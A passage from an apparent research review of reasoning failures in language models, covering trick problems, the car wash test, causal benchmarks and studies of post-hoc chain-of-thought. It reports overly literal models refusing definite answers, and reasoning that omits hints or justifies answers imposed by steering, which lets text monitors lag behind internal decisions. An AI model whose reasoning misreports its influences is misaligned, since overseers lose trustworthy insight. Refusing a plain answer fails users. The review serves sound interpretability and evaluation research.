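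In RoR-Bench, adding the statement raised accuracy on the altered problems by only 5 points on average, much less than would be expected if the models had only been correcting typing errors. It also lowered accuracy on the originals by 3 points, partly because some models became too literal. For example, when asked whether a game was fair, they questioned the definition of "fair" and would not give a definite answer. With the statement in both prompts, average accuracy was still about 44 points lower on the altered problems than on the originals.

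The defence explains some of the errors. With the statement, o1 scored 11 points higher, which closed about a fifth of its original gap. The true share could be larger, because a user can sincerely vouch for a problem without noticing a slip in it, and a model that overlooks a changed condition may overlook the statement too. But some of the other cases are hard to explain as typing errors. One of Jang and colleagues' puzzles included a sentence stating that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, the well-known puzzle about moving discs between pegs. A reasoning model treated this as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi, although a user would not type a whole sentence ruling out a puzzle by accident.

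Even when the user probably made a mistake, the model should point out that it is answering a different question from the one written. Otherwise, a user who meant the words literally has no way to tell that the answer is for another problem.

The models may also have done poorly because the trick questions were unexpected. To test this, Yan and colleagues first showed them five other altered problems with solutions. This raised accuracy by about 10 points on average for nine of the main models, and o1 reached 43.9%. Showing o1 the original version of the problem with its solution, plus the statement, raised its score to 49.4%, still far below its 86.1% on the originals.

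### Causal questions without their essential facts

A template can also go unnoticed because it gives the right answers. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) examines CLADDER, a program that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. A typical question describes which factors influence which, gives some probabilities, and asks whether a treatment would make an outcome more likely. The description of influences matters because simply comparing people who received the treatment with people who didn't can mislead. If doctors give a drug mainly to the sickest patients, those who take it may die more often even though it helps.

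In CLADDER's questions about average effects, however, the simple comparison nearly always works. A solver only has to compare the first two probabilities and check whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease. Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on superficial features of the text. It averaged 87% across all question types, about the same as current language models.

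They then deleted information from 9,866 newly generated questions and tested five leading models. Removing the background conditions, the description of influences, or both lowered overall accuracy by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points, even though a formal solution needs them. Removing the first probability, the second, or all of them lowered accuracy more, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above the 50% expected from guessing.

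Clarke and colleagues argue that accuracy should have fallen to 50% in all three cases. But 50% is too low to expect when only one probability is missing. If a patient's chance of recovery is 90% with a treatment, the unknown chance without it is probably lower. If both values were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%, guessing this way would be right 75% of the time. When every probability is missing, this kind of guessing is impossible, though the wording and general knowledge could still lead to correct answers.

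Some answers also depended on parts of the input that should not matter. Clarke and colleagues deleted one token at a time from a few questions and ran each version 100 times on GPT-5.2. Deleting "hard" from "hard-working" in one question lowered accuracy from 100% to about 0%. On a nearly identical question, accuracy was 8% before any deletion, and deleting any one of several minor tokens raised it to almost 100%. These examples show how fragile an answer can be, but not how often this happens.

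Clarke and colleagues think the models most likely learned CLADDER's patterns from copies of its questions online. As evidence, they report that leading models scored only 49% to 52% on CounterBench, a similarly worded test of causal reasoning. But the random forest trained on CLADDER scored 79% there, so some of CLADDER's superficial patterns do carry over, and the language models do not seem to use them. Several strong models also scored almost exactly at chance on yes-or-no questions, which is odd. A fault in the prompts or scoring could produce the same result, and reading some of the wrong answers would help rule that out.

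### Walking to the car wash

The scores for altered puzzles and school problems come from early 2025 and are now dated. In February 2026, a simpler test spread online. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) recounts that a Mastodon user asked four AI assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, and all four recommended walking. The question resembles an everyday one in which the short distance is reason enough to walk, but here the car has to get there too. Opper's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* found that only 11 of the models recommended driving when asked once.

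Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how distance affects the answer. They asked seven open models about a car wash and about a coffee shop, at distances from 10 metres to 100 km, and calculated the log-odds of "walk" against "drive". In every model, the two curves had nearly the same shape:

log-odds of walking to the car wash ≈ log-odds of walking to a coffee shop at that distance − a constant

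This has the form of Bayes' rule, with the usual answer for that distance as the prior and the need for the car as the evidence. The evidence reduced the odds of walking by a factor of 7 to 24,000, depending on the model. It should have ruled out walking at any distance, but in six of the seven models the preference for walking short distances outweighed it, and they switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 km.

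The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, usually gave the right answer, but its curve had the same shape. Its odds of choosing walking for a coffee shop 10 metres away were only about 2.5 to 1, so a small amount of evidence was enough to switch its answer to driving. Li and colleagues describe the pattern of answers and make no claim about the computation inside the models.

A model could also pass the car wash test by recommending driving every time. To catch this, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of everyday choices in which a small edit removes a hidden requirement. In one pair, the edit replaces a couch with a lamp, which a person can carry. The table shows how often six of the ten models chose the option that satisfies the requirement, such as driving, when the requirement applied and when it did not. The difference between the two rates would be 100 percentage points for a perfect model and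 0 for one that ignores the requirement.

| Model | Requirement applies | Requirement removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 23% | 71 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 87 |

The best models score close to the human raters, although the human score is somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues kept only the pairs that most raters agreed on. The main error is now the opposite of the original one. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but 18% of the time it acted on one that no longer applied. Models can also make this error when grading. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.4 what requirement each pair was about and asked it to grade answers, it marked as wrong 95 of 96 correct answers to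 the versions without the requirement.

Questions like the car wash one, where an object has to be at the destination, remain the hardest. The ten models met this requirement 73% of the time, compared with 92% to 100% for other kinds. When asked about going across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they chose to drive only 46% of the time.

### How much has changed

These results suggest that by July 2026, when Li and colleagues tested the models, the best ones handled most everyday hidden requirements about as well as people do. The improvement since early 2025 is hard to quantify because the two tests differ. RoR-Bench uses school problems with open-ended answers, whereas Li and colleagues offered two options, so guessing would be right half the time. Rerunning RoR-Bench on current models would give a direct comparison, provided its problems have not entered their training data.

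Models still often fail harder tests. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 requests that are physically impossible, such as using a lighter 50 metres under water, but full of numbers that could prompt a model to calculate. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, noticing the problem and declining to make a plan in 54.8% of cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%, and eight of the twelve models did so in less than 30%. Wu and colleagues kept only requests that had already fooled a strong model, so these figures are a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use.

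The models often had the knowledge they needed. GLM-5.1 recognised the impossibility in 44% of cases and went along with the request anyway. When Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked only about the underlying fact, the models answered correctly more than 90% of the time. The form of the original request still led them to calculate, much as Llama 3 spelled out "infidel" correctly and then answered "infield".

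*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gives people and models a similar test, using 30 pairs of riddles. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which ordinary counting explains. A model can't solve both versions by always looking for a trick or by always reading literally.

The results of the two 2026 studies differ on whether better prompts help. Wu and colleagues report large gains from telling models to check first whether a request is feasible. However, all the requests they tested are impossible, so a prompt that made a model object to everything would also raise its score. Li and colleagues scored both versions of each pair and found that only one of twelve prompt-model combinations improved the difference between the two versions, by 4 points.

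A prompt that works alone can also fail inside a longer one. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the car wash question with a set of reasoning steps, and the model correctly recommended driving in all 100 trials. With the same steps inside two longer prompts like those companies use in their products, it recommended driving in 0 of 20 trials for one prompt and 6 of 20 for the other. Four of those six correct answers never mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash.

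## Reasoning written after the answer is settled

A model that has to show its work for 7 × 8 might reach 56 as soon as it reads the question, and only then write "7 × 4 = 28, and 28 × 2 = 56". The answer would still depend on the problem, since 7 × 9 would have given 63. The steps are also a valid check, so they need not mislead anyone. Research on this kind of reasoning often conflates three claims that need different tests.

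| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The answer was fixed early | Read or force the answer before the reasoning is complete, and see whether later text can still change it |
| The answer came from a prior | Remove or change the problem, and compare the early answers |
| The text misreports the process | Change something that affects the answer, and see whether the text mentions it |

### Answers present before the first step

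Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, gave five small instruction-tuned models four kinds of questions with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. They recorded the activations at the colon of "Let's think step by step:", just before the reasoning starts. To build a probe, they took the average activations for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and subtracted the average for "no". The probe scores new questions by how closely their activations match the resulting direction.

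The reported AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random "yes" question higher than a random "no" question. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. It ranged from 0.81 to 1.00 on sport, social norms and anachronisms, but only from 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. Reasoning also helped most on logical deduction, where Gemma 2 9B's score rose from 65.4% without reasoning to 89.6% with it. On social norms, its score went from 89.8% to 88.6%.

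The 89.8% figure also makes it unlikely that the early answers came from a prior. Each option has the same meaning in every question, so if both answers are equally common, a model that ignored the situation described would be right only about half the time. Gemma must have used that situation to work out the answer at once.

A model can still change an answer it settled on early. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. When they replaced it with misleading reasoning, more than half of the answers about anachronisms changed in every model, although reasoning did little to improve accuracy on that task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also distinguishes whether a model needs its reasoning from whether wrong reasoning constrains what follows.

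Cox and colleagues also pushed the activations towards the opposite answer while the models wrote. Some models then invented a fact to fit, such as "Lionel Messi is a basketball player", and others stated true facts but drew a conclusion that did not follow. The push continued while the models gave their answers, so it may have changed the answers directly. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on decisions about whether to call a software tool. Steering the activations reversed 7% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, and the reasoning often justified the new decision. These experiments show that a model can write reasons for a choice that researchers imposed on it, but they don't show how often models justify an already settled answer without such intervention.

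*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) describes cases where nobody planted an answer. The reasoning is often sound and accounts for the facts, but the final answer does not follow from it. A careful reader can spot such cases without a probe.

### Easy questions and hard ones

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They used MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. At each point in the reasoning, they predicted the model's final answer in three ways:

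- A probe combined the activations from all the text so far. Probes that used a single token did little better than chance.
- Forced answering cut the reasoning off and asked the model for its choice.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the answer that the model had committed to, or wrote "N/A".

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start, while the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measure "performativity" as the difference between how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rise, so zero means that they rise at the same rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227. Among versions of DeepSeek-R1, the largest had a readable answer earliest, and the 1.5-billion-parameter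 one started near chance.

The gap measures what the text has not yet revealed, and a text can withhold an answer without saying anything false. A model that discusses all four options before naming one does this, as a teacher might. DeepSeek-R1 came closer to misreporting when asked what "New World Order" meant. It wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed above 90%.

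In another example, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that would have been right in Python 2. At step 38, the model identified the question as being about Python 3, and the answer changed in both the text and the probe. The early answer was therefore not final, though it may well have come from a prior, since older code is common online.

Signs of doubt (backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations) occurred in 2.0% of steps when the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90%, and in 4.5% otherwise. Whether they came before or after a change in the probe's prediction varied with the model and dataset.

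None of these tests removed the question, so they can't show how much of an early answer came from the options alone. Models can often score above chance on MMLU when they see only the options. Forcing an immediate answer with and without the question would show how much the question contributes.

### Reading the next word by mistake

A probe that predicts a model's final answer may instead be detecting the name the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, point out that just before a model writes a candidate's name, its activations must contain the information needed to write it. They tested this on artificial puzzles with several candidates, at the points where Qwen3.5-4B was about to mention a wrong one. One probe predicted the next name with 96.6% accuracy. Another, trained on the same activations to predict the final answer,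 was 22.1% accurate, compared with 18.6% for guessing.

The final answer became readable just before the model wrote it. Accuracy was 18.2% sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion and 85.7% one token before. A researcher who tested only the later position could conclude that the model had decided on an answer when it was only starting to write the word.

Han and colleagues found the opposite in Qwen3-8B on MMLU. The final-answer probe beat its baseline by 62.8 percentage points, while the next-mention probe beat its baseline by only 23.0. The final-answer probe could predict the answer even before the model had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, it predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5%, so it was not just solving the questions itself. This supports the early answers reported in *Reasoning Theater*,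 at least for MMLU. The two experiments used different models, tasks, positions and types of probe, so the reason for the reversal is unknown.

Even when a probe can read an answer from the model, the model may not give that answer if asked. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compared probes with the answers the model gave directly at different points in its reasoning. The direct answer usually became and stayed correct only near the end.

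### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used forced answering to find the sentence at which an answer settles. They cut the reasoning after each sentence, added words such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and recorded the model's confidence in its answer. The *commitment boundary* is the sentence that increases this confidence the most. For example, if the confidences after five successive sentences were 0.10, 0.15, 0.12, 0.88 and 0.90, the boundary would be the fourth sentence, which adds 0.76.

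One study tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model on two sets of maths problems, a set of logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-20b on the easier maths set, the largest increase in the answer's probability was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The largest increase came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning in Gemma and 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b. Afterwards, the models kept hedging and rechecking, but the answer's probability barely changed.

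The sample included only chains where the model answered wrongly without reasoning and where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5. In these chains, the text before the boundary helped to produce the answer, so the results don't mean that the answers were settled from the start. Some chains also included confident wrong guesses that the model later revised.

To check that the later text matters less, Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME 2025:

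| Share of numbers altered | Answer kept, numbers altered before the boundary | Answer kept, numbers altered after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is biased toward their conclusion, because the model still had the intact earlier text when they altered the later text, but had no later text at all when they altered the earlier text. Even so, altering half of the later numbers changed 28% of the answers. Errors in the later sentences can therefore change the answer, even if those sentences add nothing when they are correct.

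A probe that detects the boundary can stop the reasoning early. Gemma had the largest typical saving, 55% of the tokens, on the easier maths set. But stopping early also lowers accuracy. On that set, gpt-oss-20b kept 89% of its usual accuracy when it saved 39% of the tokens, and 98% when it saved 26%. On the logic puzzles, its accuracy fell from 97% to 86% while it saved only 6%. Scalena and colleagues warn against calling the later steps useless, since they may help with follow-up questions or in other ways that a forced answer can't measure.

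### Deleting one step at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 models through their public interfaces, without access to activations. They measured *necessity*, the share of reasoning sentences whose removal changes the answer, and *sufficiency*, the share that lead to the original answer on their own. The table gives both for five of the models, in percent.

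| Model | Film reviews, necessity | Film reviews, sufficiency | School maths, necessity | School maths, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 98.2 | 8.8 | 80.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8 | 91.4 | 4.8 | 88.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.5 | 79.5 | 1.4 | 90.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B distilled | 39.8 | 44.3 | 91.3 | 5.7 |
| o4-mini | 88.3 | 1.6 | 87.5 | 1.7 |

Basu and Chakraborty sort the results into three modes. In "genuine" reasoning, the text raises accuracy and individual steps matter. In "scaffolding", the text raises accuracy but no particular step matters. In "decoration", the text doesn't raise accuracy and no particular step matters.

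A low necessity score has two innocent explanations. One is that the model can solve the problem again. The film review prompt includes the whole review alongside the remaining steps, so GPT-5.4 can reread it. The answer then depends on the review, regardless of which steps are removed.

The other is duplication, as when a chain works out a total and then checks it by another method. Two complete routes to an answer are enough to bring necessity down to zero, because deleting any one step leaves the other route intact. Basu and Chakraborty reply that with k independent routes, necessity can be at most 1/k, so GPT-5.4's 0.1% would imply at least 1,000 routes. But that bound actually implies at most 1,000 routes.

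The high scores also look doubtful. A film review is either positive or negative, so guessing would match the original answer about half the time, but o4-mini matched it only 1.6% of the time with a single step. Perhaps many of its replies contained no readable answer and were counted as changed. The same problem may affect Kimi, whose 94-point gain from reasoning in maths is the main example of scaffolding. Kimi scored 0% to 3% on film reviews when asked to answer directly. Basu and Chakraborty tried three prompt formats and concluded that it can't answer without reasoning, but guessing would still be right about half the time.

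### First guesses and repeated checking

An early guess can affect the reasoning without deciding the answer. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) had reasoning models answer each question 64 times without reasoning, then measured how far these guesses were from the model's answer after reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's most common guess was right for 55.8% of letter-counting questions asked in Chinese, while its answer after reasoning was right for 99.2%. On AIME 2024, the figures were 3.3% and 76.7%.

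The reasoning was longer when the guesses were further from the reasoned answer. Across three models and three tasks, the half of the questions with the larger mismatch took 21% to 43% more tokens. The models took about as long to reach their first reasoned answer in both halves, so the extra text was mostly rechecking.

To test for a cause, Dang and colleagues deleted the question as soon as a distilled 14-billion-parameter model had written its first answer, and let it continue from its own reasoning. They measured the reduction in the remaining text:

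reduction = (original length − new length) / (original length − position of the first answer)

On AIME 2024, this share was (10,796 − 7,706) / (10,796 − 5,023), or 53.5%. On the other four datasets, it ranged from 31% to 36%. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on letter counting and rose on the harder tasks, partly because the model got stuck in loops less often.

Deleting the question also removes what the model would check its answer against, so shorter reasoning alone doesn't prove that the first guess caused the rechecking. Better evidence is that the gap between questions with large and small mismatches narrowed, from 43.1% to 12.5% on AIME 2024. Dang and colleagues also trained the model on statements of correct or incorrect letter counts. Incorrect statements lengthened its reasoning from 356 to 455 tokens compared with a control, and correct ones shortened it from 601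 to 412.

The model forms its first guess from the question, so this guess, which Dang and colleagues call an "internal bias", is a prior only in the sense that it comes before the reasoning. Showing that it is also a language prior would require comparing it with the guesses the model makes when the question is missing or altered.

### Wording that carries the answer

Removing the question midway leaves the model's own words in place, and these can favour an answer without stating it. In *Challenging the Explanation Based on Preceding Tokens*, Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2026) started with "A student listened to Einstein's lecture, and", which a model continues with "he learned the theory of" and then "relativity". They replaced Einstein with Lily, which removes the reason to expect "relativity", and compared "he learned the theory of" with a paraphrase, "he studied the principle of".

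With Lily in the prompt, the original wording raised the log-odds of the original answer in Llama 2 7B by an average of 2.24 compared with the paraphrase. If these are natural logarithms, the odds rose about ninefold. In a distilled DeepSeek model, the original wording raised the odds of that answer in 58.8% of cases and slightly lowered them in the rest.

Huang and colleagues suggest that a model may choose such words to help itself reach the answer. A simpler explanation is that "theory of relativity" is a common phrase, so "relativity" is likely to follow "theory of" whoever gave the lecture. The paraphrase keeps the meaning but no longer contains the phrase. The sample also seems tiny, since all the reported percentages are multiples of one seventeenth. Huang and colleagues accept that their examples are not strict chains of thought. The result still matters for ablations. If an answer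 stays the same after its evidence is removed, the model may have fixed it earlier, or may be producing it again from the remaining words.

### What models say about their influences

Experiments in which researchers know what influenced an answer provide direct evidence that written reasoning can misreport it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a test that added a hint such as "the answer is C" to the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The hint is part of the input, so written reasoning can omit the cause of an answer even when the answer did not come from a prior.

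Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, deleted one earlier word at a time and noted when this changed the model's most likely next word. In one case, deleting "and" lowered the probability of "complete" from 14.4% to 8.5%, so "significant", at 12.1%, became the most likely next word. The researchers then asked the same model whether deleting the word would change its prediction.

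Two Qwen3.5 and two Gemma 3 models wrongly denied the effect for 10.7% to 79.7% of such words. In a similar test of how words in the prompt affected the whole response, they denied it for 9.1% to 68.0%. That test's instructions described common function words as almost always filler, which probably raised the denial rates.

The study's questions covered only words that had an effect, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored perfectly on self-awareness. Many of the effects may also be trivial, because a small change is enough to switch the output between two words with similar probabilities.

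The models were better at judging which words *should* matter. Of 150 words that Qwen3.5-4B had judged irrelevant, people rated 87% as unnecessary to the reasoning. Jiang and colleagues then largely blocked the influence of one prompt word on the response and had the model answer again. Blocking the most influential of the words the model had judged irrelevant raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on school maths problems from 72.3% to 81.2%. Blocking the most influential word overall lowered it to 44.2%, probably because that word was often a number the problem needed.
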